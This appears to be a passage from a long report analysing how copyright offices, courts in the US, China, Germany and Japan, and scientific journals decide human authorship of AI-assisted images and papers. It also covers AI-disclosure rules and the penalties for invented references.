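Lee welcomes the Office's decision on Keirsey's picture but calls this distinction false, because inpainting also involves writing prompts. He accepts that inpainting gives people more direct control over parts of the image, but he thinks the Office should ask only whether a person made a minimally creative selection or arrangement, by whatever means.

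Lee is right that Keirsey didn't draw the cheese. Keirsey marked a region, typed some words and accepted a result, and the model determined how the cheese melted. But he also chose where each change would go and what would stay the same, which an ordinary text prompt leaves largely to the program. He repeated this process to build up a layout one piece at a time. The Office doesn't count picking one output from several as authorship, so its decision makes sense only if the 35 choices together amounted to more than each did alone. It hasn't said how many would have been enough.

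Lee's objection is stronger when a prompt describes a layout in words. Suppose someone asks for a face with a third eye in the forehead and a slice of cheese melting over the hair, and the program produces exactly that. This person has chosen the same elements and positions as someone who inpainted them, but the Copyright Office would probably not register the image.

*Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* (Ladhani, 2026) compares six of the Office's decisions and describes Keirsey as manually erasing and adjusting parts of the image. Ladhani says that if he had only instructed the model to make the changes, he would probably have done too little. Invoke's account is closer to Keirsey instructing the model. The picture that the Office registered might therefore fail her proposed test if the test were applied to what he actually did.

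### A drawing and a photograph

Kashtanova made another picture, *Rose Enigma*, by feeding a hand-drawn illustration into an image generator with a prompt for a photorealistic "young cyborg woman" with flowers coming out of her head. The Office could still see much of the drawing in the output, including the outline of a mask, the position of the nose and mouth, and the shape and placement of four leaves. Kashtanova disclaimed "any non-human expression", such as the realistic depth of the lips and rosebuds and the lighting in the background. The Office registered the picture but limited the registration to human work that was "clearly perceptible" in it and separable from the rest.

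Ankit Sahni, an intellectual property lawyer from New Delhi, gave an app called RAGHAV a photograph he had taken of a sunset, Vincent van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and a number that set how strongly the app should apply the painting's style. The app generated an image, *Suryast*, which Sahni did not change. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register SURYAST* (2023) explains why its Review Board refused to register the image.

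Sahni originally named RAGHAV as a co-author. When the examiner asked how he had used it, he sent a 17-page account that described the app's contribution as "distinct, disparate and independent" from his own. After the first refusal, he asked to remove RAGHAV as an author, and he later argued that it was only an assistive tool, like Photoshop applying colours on command. The Board cited his earlier account against him. It also held that his choice of inputs amounted only to the idea of an altered version of his photograph in the style of *The Starry Night*.

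It is hard to accept the Board's claim that Sahni did not control whether the sunset, clouds and building would appear or where they would be placed. The Board also describes RAGHAV as generating an image with the same "content" as the photograph, and Sahni had already placed the building and the sky when he took the picture. The Board's argument is stronger for the colours, which he did not choose individually.

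The decision is also hard to reconcile with *Rose Enigma*. The Board treated Sahni's photograph as a separate, earlier work and looked for human authorship only in what the app had added. It said he could register the photograph but not the restyled version. Kashtanova's drawing was also a separate, earlier work, but the Office let the *Rose Enigma* registration cover the parts of the drawing that remained visible. In a footnote to its 2025 report, the Office explains that *Rose Enigma* clearly showed the artist's own work and *Suryast* did not. Kashtanova had also disclaimed the AI's part, while Sahni claimed to be the author of the whole picture.

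Lawyers who have written about *Suryast* disagree about whether the photograph is still visible under the new style, which is a matter of judgement. Ladhani says Sahni's photographic contribution could no longer be distinguished in the result. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) describes both the photograph and the choice of style as directly perceptible in the image.

Sahni's side sued the Office in federal court in California on 8 May 2026. As IP & Media Law Updates explains, the suit relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions by government agencies. The suit accuses the Office of applying a blanket rule without considering the facts of his case. If he wins, the court might only tell the Office to review the picture again. That account and Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from May 2026* (2026) cover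 the case only up to the complaint.

Sahni has also registered *Suryast* in Canada, where the entry lists the AI program as an author. CIPPIC (2025), a Canadian public-interest law clinic, has asked the Federal Court to cancel or correct the registration.

### What an examiner can check

Ladhani thinks the Office reasons uniformly but lacks a transparent method. In most decisions, the Office protects what it can trace to a person and excludes the rest. The *Suryast* decision is the hardest to fit into this pattern.

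The examiner traces the human contribution differently in each case. The arrangement in *Zarya of the Dawn* is visible in the book, although the examiner still has to believe that Kashtanova made it. For *Rose Enigma*, the examiner can compare the drawing with the output. The finished cheese picture doesn't show that a person placed the cheese, because a single prompt might have produced something similar. For this kind of claim, the examiner has to rely almost entirely on the record of how the applicant made the picture.

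Invoke supplied that record with its own software, which saves each accepted inpainted region as a separate layer. The company had a commercial interest in the result, since a registration would help it sell the software. That doesn't make the record false, and an examiner could check whether the layers combine to form the finished picture and match the edits in the video. It would be much harder to tell whether the applicant had rehearsed the session, or whether another program had suggested which regions to change. The layers also leave out rejected attempts, evidence that was also missing in Allen's case.

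Applicants also decide how much to reveal. Sahni gave a detailed account and the Board quoted it against him, while Allen kept his prompts secret. An applicant whose records show little control over the image has a reason to send only a short statement, which is usually all the Office asks for. The Office receives about half a million applications a year and has promised never to demand a detailed spreadsheet of every use of AI. For *Zarya of the Dawn*, it asked about the images only after Kashtanova had posted about them.

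An artist who made the same 35 choices as Keirsey but didn't record them would probably struggle to get the same registration. Ladhani thinks it is reasonable to require a detailed record when the human contribution isn't visible in the picture, and notes that software can now keep one. Patry is less optimistic about access, because few applicants will have the tools and lawyers that Invoke had from the start.

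Winshel expects such registrations to face their real test when their owners sue for infringement. Someone accused of copying *A Single Piece of American Cheese* would have more time than an examiner to review the video and a much stronger reason to look for gaps in it.

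## How courts outside the United States treat prompts

Copyright in China and Germany does not depend on registration, so courts there usually consider whether a person meaningfully directed an AI-generated image only when someone sues over a copy of it. In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a person who had prompted an AI system owned the copyright in the resulting picture. Chinese courts have since asked claimants for more proof. A German court rejected a claim even though the claimant had a record of his prompts.

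### Li v. Liu

In the Beijing Internet Court case *Li v. Liu* (2023), the plaintiff, Li, had used Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator, to make a portrait of a young woman in February 2023. Li posted the picture on the social media platform Xiaohongshu with the label "AI illustration". A few days later, a blogger called Liu used it to illustrate a poem. Liu's copy lacked the platform's watermark, which carried Li's user number. Li sued for an apology and 5,000 yuan.

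Li had wanted a close-up of a woman at dusk that looked like a photograph. Li picked a base model and a smaller add-on model that other users had shared online, then wrote a prompt describing the type of picture, the subject, the setting and the style. The details included black eyes, reddish-brown plaits, the light of the hour before sunset and film grain. Li also used a long "negative" prompt, which listed what to leave out, from cartoons to missing fingers. Li had written only one group of these terms and copied the rest from a forum.

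Li also set the image's height, the number of processing steps, how closely the program should follow the prompt, and the seed for the starting noise. After generating a first image, Li changed the strength of the add-on model to 0.75, then changed the seed from 2692150200 to 2692150199, and finally added words such as "shy", "elegant" and "cool pose" to the prompt. Each change produced a new image, and Liu used the last one.

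The court accepted that the model had "drawn" nearly all the lines and colours. It still found that the picture expressed Li's personality, because Li had designed the figure through the prompts, set the layout through the parameters, and judged each result before making changes. In the court's view, an image reflects a person more strongly when the description is clear, specific and different from what others would ask for.

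The judges also considered the comparison with a client who commissions a painter, which the US Copyright Office uses too. They agreed that the painter is normally the author, but reasoned that a painter has a will and puts their own judgement into the work, whereas an AI model has no free will and is not a legal person. The court concluded that Li had simply used a tool and had no rival for authorship. It compared Stable Diffusion to a smartphone camera, which does far more of the work than older cameras did but leaves the photographer with the copyright. The model's developers had no claim either, since they did not help make the picture and their licence disclaimed rights in the output.

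This argument is a stronger reason to rule out the AI as author than to conclude that Li was one, because a picture can have no author. The US Copyright Office takes that view of the parts of an image that no person controlled. The court therefore had to rely heavily on Li's choices, and some of them were weak evidence of authorship. At the trial, Li changed individual prompts and settings and got different pictures, and the court inferred that different people would make different things with the program. But changing the seed by one also produces a different picture, and nobody could have an artistic reason to prefer the seed 2692150199 before seeing its output.

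Li had stronger evidence from experience with aspect ratios. Li told the court that a ratio of 1:1 tended to produce a close-up, 3:2 a half-length portrait and 2:1 a full-length one, while 1:2 might produce two people. These claims are specific enough to test, unlike Jason Allen's similar claim about Midjourney.

Liu argued that AI pictures were nearly worthless and submitted an online listing that offered almost 20,000 of them for 4.99 yuan. The court could not tell whether those pictures were comparable to Li's. It awarded Li 500 yuan (about 70 US dollars), the lowest sum the statute allows when the loss can't be determined. It also ordered Liu to post an apology for at least 24 hours for infringing Li's rights to be named as the author and to control the picture's distribution online. The judges added that Li had a duty to tell the public about the use of AI, and had met it by labeling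 the picture an "AI illustration."

### Chinese courts ask for records

Li proved the picture's origin with a video that re-enacted the process from the first download to the fourth image. The court accepted the video because Liu offered no contrary evidence. The Beijing Internet Court has since included the ruling in a list of "typical cases", according to China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*. Typical cases guide other Chinese courts but do not bind them. The next few courts examined the evidence more closely.

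In a case that the Changshu People's Court announced in March 2025, the plaintiff, Lin, had used Midjourney and then Photoshop to make a picture of half a heart standing on water in front of a city, completed by its reflection. *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) recounts that an inflatables company and a property company posted very similar images. *Chinese Court Again Rules AI-Generated Images Are Eligible for Copyright Protection* (China IP Law Update) reports that the judges logged in to Midjourney during the proceedings and looked at the user information, the changes to the prompts and the successive images, rather than relying on Lin's description of the work. The court found that Lin's revisions in Midjourney and Photoshop showed an original selection and arrangement.

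The Zhangjiagang People's Court, in the same province, ruled against a designer called Feng on 19 March 2025. China Law Insight calls *Feng v. Dongshan* the first Chinese case to deny copyright to AI-generated pictures. Feng had used Midjourney to make three images of butterfly-shaped children's chairs and posted them with the prompt, hoping to interest furniture makers. Someone else then began selling a similar chair. Technology's Legal Edge's *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (2025) quotes the prompt, which asked for a jelly texture, the "shape of cute pink butterfly", a glass texture and a light background.

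The judge asked Feng to recreate the process, but according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright*, the same words produced a completely different chair. This result is weak evidence about whether Feng made the original pictures. Like the US Copyright Office's owl pitchers, it mainly shows how much the prompt left unspecified.

The Beijing and Zhangjiagang courts drew opposite conclusions from variation in the pictures, but they considered different kinds of variation. Li got new pictures by changing the inputs, while Feng got a different picture from the same prompt. Ideally, a claimant would show that the same inputs reproduce the picture and that different inputs change it. Li could show both, partly because Stable Diffusion let Li set the seed. This favors people who happen to use software with that control and who record the seed.

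The Beijing Internet Court dealt with the evidence most directly in a ruling it announced on 16 September 2025, described in China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*. Zhou, a content creator, claimed to have made a picture called "Cat Crystal Diamond Pendant" with an AI image generator. Zhou had posted the picture in a group chat during a business partnership with a technology company, which later used it in promotions. The company argued that both sides had chosen the material and worked on the prompts.

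Zhou had no records from when the picture was made. As Linklaters' *China* also reports, Zhou offered only recreations made during the lawsuit, and the lack of original records decided the case. The court gave the recreations little weight because Zhou had made them by giving the finished picture of the pendant to an image generator that can write descriptions of pictures. The resulting words were not the prompts that had produced the picture, and anyone with a copy of it could have done the same, including the company that Zhou was suing. Zhou lost, and an appeal court upheld the decision.

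Li's video was also made after the picture, so timing alone can't explain why the same court accepted one reconstruction and rejected the other. Li's settings reproduced the disputed image, and it would be very hard to work out the right prompt, models and ten-digit seed from the picture alone. But the video is better proof that Li had the prompt and settings than that Li had thought carefully about each step, because someone who copied them from a forum could have made the same video.

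Judge Wang Yanjie, commenting on the pendant ruling, said that whoever claims a right must supply the evidence, as with any other work. But because generating a picture takes much less intellectual effort than painting one, Wang said, a court can't assume from the picture alone that its maker did anything creative. Wang listed prompts, successive versions, sketches, and records of selection and modification as suitable evidence, and advised creators to keep detailed records as they work.

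Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, a survey by lawyers in China, describe this as a stricter approach, under which missing records or a failure to reproduce an image weakens a claim. This approach disadvantages people who did the work but kept no records, though software can easily save useful evidence, such as the account history that the Changshu judges inspected or the time-lapse video that Invoke sent to the US Copyright Office. An account history is probably more reliable than a video if the platform holds it and the claimant can't easily edit it. However, it wouldn't necessarily have settled the pendant case, because a log shows which account submitted a prompt, not which of the two business partners thought of it.

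Another claimant sought copyright in the prompts themselves. China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026) describes a plaintiff who had written six sets of Midjourney prompts for jellyfish, butterflies, mushrooms and other natural subjects in the style of the Art Nouveau artist Alphonse Mucha. Someone using another Midjourney account had entered identical prompts and obtained similar pictures. The court refused protection in November 2025. According to Li and colleagues, it reasoned that unstructured, list-like prompts are ideas and not original expression. The ruling concerns only the text, so it leaves open whether someone could own a picture made from such a list, but it seems to weaken the position of a person who contributed nothing else.

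### Three logos in Munich

The Munich Local Court (Amtsgericht), one of Germany's lowest civil courts, dismissed a claim over three AI-generated logos on 13 February 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *The 'Prompter' as Copyright Author?* calls it the first German decision on whether someone who writes prompts can be the author of the output. The plaintiff had put the logos on his website, and an acquaintance copied them onto his own. The two men had argued about whether copyright covers AI products, and the plaintiff had told the acquaintance where to find the logos and warned him that he might be sued. The court suspected that they partly wanted a legal opinion but accepted that they also had a real dispute.

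AG München's judgment *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026) starts from the European Union's definition of a work as its author's own intellectual creation, one that reflects the author's personality through free and creative choices. The court held that prompting can meet this definition, including when a person revises an image step by step. But the creative elements in the prompts must dominate the output so strongly that the whole object counts as the person's own original creation. Picking one of several suggestions is not enough by itself, and neither are general, open-ended instructions, even if there are many and they gradually change the picture.

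In Germany, the claimant also carries the burden of proof, but in a case about a logo of a laptop and a floating law book, the court had the prompts in evidence. The claimant had written two lines asking for something simple but unusual, and the court found no creative decision in them.

He had put much more work into a logo of an envelope in front of a columned building, drafting and testing a 1,700-character prompt. The court said that copyright does not reward time or diligence, and examined the prompt's wording. He had asked for a design that was "modern, minimal, and distinctly original", and suggested waves, rays, concentric circles or unfolding shapes as ways to convey communication. He had specified an exact shade of navy blue, but then told the AI to add other colours "if you deem them a good fit". The court compared the prompt to a written order to a human designer.

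The third logo, a handshake combined with a ringing bell, is the closest to Li's picture in how it was made. The plaintiff described the idea, chose one of four suggestions and then revised it repeatedly. He compared himself to a sculptor who checks the stone against the image in his mind after every step. The court distinguished revisions that only corrected mistakes, such as a finger of the wrong colour or a broken image, from open-ended requests, such as making the bell "look more artistic" or the hands "a bit more filigree". In the court's view, even a detailed instruction about which hand should have darker skin, to represent diversity, had only a minor effect on features that the AI had already shaped.

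The court's reasoning is persuasive on the open-ended requests, since asking for a more artistic bell doesn't specify what the bell should look like. It is less persuasive on the hands. The plaintiff decided that the two people should differ in skin colour, explained why, and got a result that anyone looking at the logo would notice. A court could reasonably find that this was too little to dominate the whole design. But calling it minor because the AI had drawn the hands first would count against anyone who starts with a generated draft, however much they later change.

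### The same picture in Beijing and Munich

Li's portrait and the handshake logo were made in similar ways. Each claimant described what they wanted, revised the instructions after seeing the results and kept one image. This similarity raises the question of how each claim would have fared in the other court.

Li would probably have lost in Munich. Li specified the colour of the eyes and plaits, but "perfect skin", "beautiful dynamic lighting" and "best quality" leave as much to the program as "modern, minimal" did. Changing the seed expressed no idea, and keeping the fourth picture was only a selection. To win, Li would have needed the few precise details to dominate the whole portrait. Li would probably have failed the US Copyright Office's control test as well.

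The handshake logo would have had a good chance of copyright protection in Beijing. The plaintiff's prompts showed that he had chosen the elements, asked the program to merge them and adjusted the hands over several rounds. The Beijing judges in *Li v. Liu* treated that kind of adjustment as evidence of aesthetic choice. The outcome in Zhangjiagang is harder to predict, because the court there might have wanted him to reproduce the logo, which he may not have been able to do.

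The Beijing and Munich courts both compared the user to a client who hires an artist, but they differed mainly over whether it matters that no human designer made the remaining choices. The Munich court reasoned that instructions that would not give a client copyright when sent to a designer do not give a user copyright when sent to an AI. The Beijing court reasoned that the client gets no copyright only because the designer has a will and makes choices. Without a designer, the remaining choices are the user's, and they are enough for copyright if they show some personality.

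The Munich court's reasoning is easier to defend as an account of what a person contributed. A client who writes instructions to a designer and a user who writes them to a program do the same thing, and whatever the designer or program then does adds nothing to that person's contribution. The Beijing court relied more on policy. It described encouraging creation as the core purpose of copyright and wanted people to use the newest tools. Someone who shares that aim may accept giving a user rights in a picture the user only partly determined, but those rights are then poor evidence of how closely the user directed the work.

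### Twenty thousand prompts in Japan

Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2026* (2026) reports that Japanese police referred a man to prosecutors in November 2025 for reproducing images that someone else had made with Stable Diffusion. The maker said he had given the program detailed instructions and entered more than 20,000 prompts. The police concluded that copyright protected the images and that the maker owned it.

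This is the police's view, and no court has tested it in that case. The number is more than thirty times Allen's 624, but it is weak evidence for the same reason. The Munich court would have disregarded it as a measure of effort. The Beijing court would now want to see the prompts and the intermediate images. The maker's claim that his instructions were detailed matters more, and prosecutors could check it if he kept those instructions.

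A civil court in Japan may have to decide whether a person who prompts an AI tool owns the copyright in the resulting picture. Kansai TV's *「人類皆殺しにしかねない」元開発者が警鐘のAI*, broadcast on 16 September 2026, covers a lawsuit by Sai, an Osaka company that makes pictures of hair models with ChatGPT and other tools. About 4,000 salons use the pictures in advertisements and elsewhere. Sai's head, Masaya Katano, says he specifies the purpose and mood of a picture, the person's age, origin and sex, and the colour of the hair. Sai accuses a salon in Chiba of reworking one of its pictures with AI and is seeking 26 million yen in damages, among other remedies. The salon's lawyer says that the resemblance is a coincidence and that nobody owns the copyright in an AI-generated picture.

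## Journal rules that tie authorship to responsibility

Journals, unlike copyright offices, rarely need to know who determined each sentence of a paper. The authorship rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) require an identified person to have contributed to the work. They also set an accountability test, under which that person must promise to answer for the whole work.

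### The four criteria

ICMJE recommends that authors meet all four of its criteria. An author must have contributed substantially to conceiving or designing the work, or to acquiring, analyzing or interpreting the data. The author must also have drafted the paper or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content, and must approve the final version. The fourth criterion is agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means ensuring that questions about its accuracy or integrity are investigated and resolved.

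An author can be accountable for a whole paper without being an expert in every part of it. On a paper with twenty authors, for example, the statistician need not be able to repeat the laboratory work. But ICMJE expects authors to know which co-authors are responsible for which parts, and to have confidence in the integrity of their co-authors' contributions.

The second criterion may have become slightly easier to meet. BMJ's *Authorship and contributorship* quotes the 2019 version, which required "revising" the paper critically if the author had not drafted it. The current version uses "reviewing" instead, which American Nurse takes to imply that changes will follow as needed. On that reading, someone who studies an AI system's draft closely and finds nothing to correct could still meet the criterion.

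ICMJE makes the authors collectively responsible for deciding who meets the authorship criteria, and editors do not normally check. Disputes the authors can't settle go to the institution where they did the work. ICMJE also encourages journals to publish a statement of what each person contributed, but the evidence still comes mostly from the authors themselves.

### Why an AI system cannot be an author

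ICMJE excludes chatbots from authorship because they can't take responsibility for a paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, gives the same reason in *Authorship and AI tools*. It adds that an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. *Journal AI Policies in 2026* (2026), a survey of 49 policies by the company Manusights, found that 45 rule out AI authors and the other four don't address the matter.

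This argument applies however much the AI system did. ICMJE would exclude a system that designed a study, analysed the data and wrote the paper, even though that is more than many human authors do. No employer can discipline a chatbot, it has no career to lose if the journal retracts the paper, and its developer may withdraw it before anyone notices an error. These limits apply even if the chatbot can explain an analysis when a reader asks, or find the error itself.

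Responsibility therefore falls entirely on people. Under the policy of arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, everyone who signs a paper individually takes full responsibility for its contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated" (reproduced in *ChatGPT continues to make headlines*, 2023).

### Answering for work that one barely directed

The accountability test identifies who will have to respond if a reader later finds an error, regardless of how the paper was produced, so someone who directed very little of the work can pass it honestly.

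A cardiologist might give an AI agent patient records and ask whether a certain drug shortens hospital stays. The agent chooses the analysis, runs it and writes the paper. The cardiologist spends two days checking the code and the text, understands both and approves them unchanged. She can credibly promise to be accountable, and her review probably meets the second criterion too.

The contribution criterion is harder to apply. If the cardiologist spent years collecting the records, she meets it, because a substantial contribution to acquiring the data is enough. If she downloaded them from a public database, she has to argue that her one-line question counts as conception or that her checking counts as interpretation, and both claims seem weak. Yet she directed the agent the same way in both cases. ICMJE's contribution criterion covers the whole study, including work done before anyone opened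 an AI tool, so it doesn't measure human direction either.

Long before chatbots, honorary authorship gave medical journals a reason to require that authors contribute to a paper. Honorary authors are listed on one despite doing little or none of the work, such as a department head whose name adds prestige. A department head might sincerely accept responsibility for the paper, so a rule requiring only accountability would not exclude them. ICMJE states that raising money or providing general supervision does not by itself make someone an author. By the same reasoning, giving an agent a topic and monitoring its progress shouldn't be enough for authorship.

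ICMJE relies on authors to police one another. When a department head is named as an honorary author, the colleagues who did the work usually know that the head did not. A person working alone with an AI agent may have no such colleague, so ICMJE's contribution criterion is weakest when a single person has delegated the most work.

An author who accepts responsibility also faces consequences only if somebody finds an error and the journal acts on it. That prospect may still persuade authors to check their work, but only if they think they could be caught.

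### What authors have to disclose

ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January, but did not list the authorship criteria among the changes. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* requires authors to disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. AI help with writing belongs in the acknowledgments, and AI help with data collection, analysis or figures belongs in the methods section. Authors must also describe their use of AI in the cover letter. ICMJE names no exemption for copy-editing. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, failing to disclose can count as misconduct.

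COPE similarly wants authors who used AI for writing, images or data to say so in the methods section or a similar place. Nair, writing for the author-services company Enago, reports that in August 2025 COPE added undisclosed AI involvement to its grounds for retraction.

The journal *Science* initially banned AI use, but in November 2023 its publisher abandoned what it called its "very restrictive stance", according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*. Authors could now use AI in their research or writing if they disclosed it in the cover letter and the acknowledgments and gave the tool, its version and the full prompt. The journal has since relaxed its rules further. Simanaitis (2026), in *Resisting A.I. Slop*, quotes its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, as writing that authors can use language models for some purposes, including editing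 a paper for clarity and readability, without disclosing it.

Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, has instead tightened its disclosure rules. An earlier Springer policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, exempted AI-assisted copy-editing from declaration, but *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* now tells authors to declare it.

*Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) also sorts uses of AI by risk. Polishing language is "green", and the publisher only encourages authors to disclose it, which seems to conflict with the instruction to declare copy-editing. "Amber" uses include extensive copy-editing and suggesting methods. Authors must disclose and verify these, and their own judgement must be "demonstrable", although the publisher doesn't explain how to demonstrate it. The publisher forbids "red" uses, which include generating hypotheses or conclusions with AI and presenting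 them as human work.

Under Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*, authors need not declare basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation, but should disclose substantive changes to sentence structure or to the organisation of a passage. A chatbot asked to improve a paragraph may make both kinds of change at once. Whether the edited paragraph requires a declaration could depend on the journal.

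None of these rules sets a numerical minimum for the human share of the work. Springer Nature comes closest to a limit, advising authors not to use AI to write entire manuscripts or interpret data. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a stricter rule for its 2026 position papers, which argue for a point of view. Human authors must have "substantially written" the paper, using AI only for copy-editing or similarly peripheral changes, and must attest to this at submission.

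NeurIPS requires a minimum share of human writing but not of human thinking, since it lets authors use AI in the research behind the paper. A person could take the thesis and every supporting argument from a chatbot and still comply by writing them up in their own words. Someone who worked out the whole argument and dictated it to a chatbot would break the rule. The second person could fare better under ICMJE's criteria, which accept critical review in place of drafting.

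Few of these policies require evidence beyond the authors' statement, but the Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* reserves the right to request an author's prompts and outputs. Those records could show who proposed an idea, if the author kept them.

### How many authors disclose

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, studied 5,114 leading journals and more than 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. They used one language model to classify each journal's policy and another to check the classification, then settled disagreements by hand. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required disclosure, 27 banned AI use, two allowed it without requiring disclosure, and 1,529 had no identifiable policy. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

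He and Bu then estimated how much of the papers' abstracts AI had generated, using a statistical method that works on large groups of texts but not on individual papers. The share rose sharply from 2023, about equally fast in journals with and without policies. Almost all the policies permit AI for writing and editing, so there was little reason to expect them to reduce its use.

He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing. The rate reached 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. They estimated the ratio of AI use to disclosure in that quarter at about 40 to 1, though this is rough because it compares a share of content with a share of papers.

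The gap may be smaller than that. He and Bu counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments sections, but Elsevier recommends a separate declaration, which their count could have missed. Some journals may also have introduced their policies too recently to affect the papers. Most importantly, the method for detecting AI text can't distinguish text that AI polished from text it generated entirely, so an unknown number of authors who disclosed nothing may have used AI only in ways their journal exempted. The method may also misclassify formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, as AI text.

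Medical journals have recorded higher rates. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters in which 3.3% to 5.7% of authors submitting to JAMA Network and BMJ journals disclosed AI use. These rates are roughly ten times He and Bu's highest figure, but are probably still undercounts. In the JAMA Network submissions, 68% of the disclosed uses were for correcting or refining language.

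Estimates of actual AI use vary with what researchers count. He and Bu cite a report in *Nature* that about 14% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 contained words typical of language models. Pangram Labs, an AI-detection company, scanned 19,490 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR for 2026. It classed 1% as fully AI-generated and found that 9% contained more than 50% AI-generated text, according to daily.dev's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*. These estimates are based on wording, so they would miss an AI-designed experiment that a person wrote up unaided.

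Researchers disagree about why authors don't disclose AI use. He and Bu suggest that authors are unsure what they must report and fear that reviewers will think less of their work, which leads to a "cautious approach". Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that he would call the omission a lie, and compared it to hiding a conflict of interest. Glynn also blamed publishers for exempting "light editing", which has no clear boundary. This second criticism somewhat weakens the first, since it is hard to accuse authors of lying when the rules don't make clear what they must disclose.

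Even authors who are willing to disclose their use of AI may struggle to do so. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) argues that authors find disclosure demanding and worry about how their use of AI will come across, while publishers treat it as simple reporting. ICLR now supplies a template in which authors list the tasks they used AI for and the tasks they did not. This should make the statements more informative, because an author who leaves a use of AI off the first list has to deny it in the second.

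### Penalties for invented references

Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist. An editor can check a reference without knowing how the authors worked, so invented references are unusually convenient evidence.

In May 2026 arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples include citations of non-existent papers and leftover AI-generated notes with instructions to insert the actual experimental results. A suspended author can apply to return after a year, but arXiv may then accept only peer-reviewed work, typically until the author has submitted three such papers. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity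 experts welcomed the bans but doubted that arXiv could enforce them at scale.

Conferences have penalized many papers at once. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR (2026) had at least three people look at each paper with flagged references, rejected every paper with a confirmed fake reference, and offered an appeal. ICLR also rejects papers whose authors used AI extensively without disclosing it. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) found non-existent references in over 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference, and withdrew the acceptances regardless of whether a person or an AI system had invented the references. This fits the accountability test well, because the authors had put their names to the references either way.

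A fake reference is good evidence that nobody checked that reference, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the paper. An independent analysis found at least 53 papers with invented references among those accepted for NeurIPS 2025. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026) asks what one can conclude about the quality of such papers and whether conferences should retract or correct them. Checking for fake references might catch a researcher who ran every experiment personally but let a chatbot format the bibliography, and would miss one who delegated everything and then ran a program to confirm that each reference exists. As more authors use such programs, a bibliography without fake references will be weaker evidence that a person read the paper.

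Sigurðsson expects the same trouble with arXiv's own screening tools, which soon go out of date as AI systems change and authors adapt. The staff also have far more to screen. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost double the number two years earlier. Moderators used to be able to restrict anyone who submitted far more papers than one person could practically write. AI has made that limit unclear, so on 1 October arXiv introduced an updated limit on submission rates for all authors as a stopgap.

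arXiv had earlier stopped accepting unpublished review articles in computer science, citing the amount of AI-generated text in them. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, found that AI text was indeed more common in reviews, but estimated that there were almost six times as many AI-generated papers of other kinds. A rule based on the type of paper is cheap to apply, but it turns away reviews that people wrote themselves and misses most of the papers that worried arXiv.

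Even finding the responsible person can be difficult. arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, but only if they agreed to appear on the paper. If someone submitted a paper for a collaboration of thousands without permission, arXiv would leave the collaboration to identify and discipline that person, though it might also suspend them. Sigurðsson says there have been several cases in which a member bypassed the internal approval process or an outsider added a collaboration's name without telling it. An author list is therefore only a claim that the people on it have accepted responsibility, and arXiv may not discover that the claim is false until it tries to hold them responsible.

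## Credit for research done mostly by AI

Agents4Science, an online conference held on 22 October 2025, reversed journals' usual rule against AI authors. It required every paper to have an AI system as its lead author and allowed people only as co-authors. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) argues that bans on AI authors encourage researchers to hide or play down what AI contributed.

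### Four grades for four stages

Agents4Science told participants that people could act as advisers, offering ideas, checking outputs and giving feedback. The AI agent had to do the coding, make the figures and write the text. The organisers also welcomed papers with no human input but would not accept research done mainly by people.

Submitters to Agents4Science graded AI's share of four stages from A to D: developing the hypothesis, designing and carrying out the experiment, analysing the results, and writing the paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) defines the grades. An A means humans did at least 95% of the stage, a B means humans did 50–95%, a C means AI did 50–95%, and a D means AI did at least 95%.

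The conference received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models reviewed the other 253, and the 79 papers that averaged at least 4 out of 6 went to a human expert. The organisers accepted 48.

The most common pattern among submissions was a D for every stage, found in 23.3% of them and in 14.9% of accepted papers. AI did most of the work in every stage (a C or a D throughout) in 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers. People contributed more to hypotheses and experimental design, and AI did more of the analysis and writing, much as Kim and colleagues found in their conversation logs.

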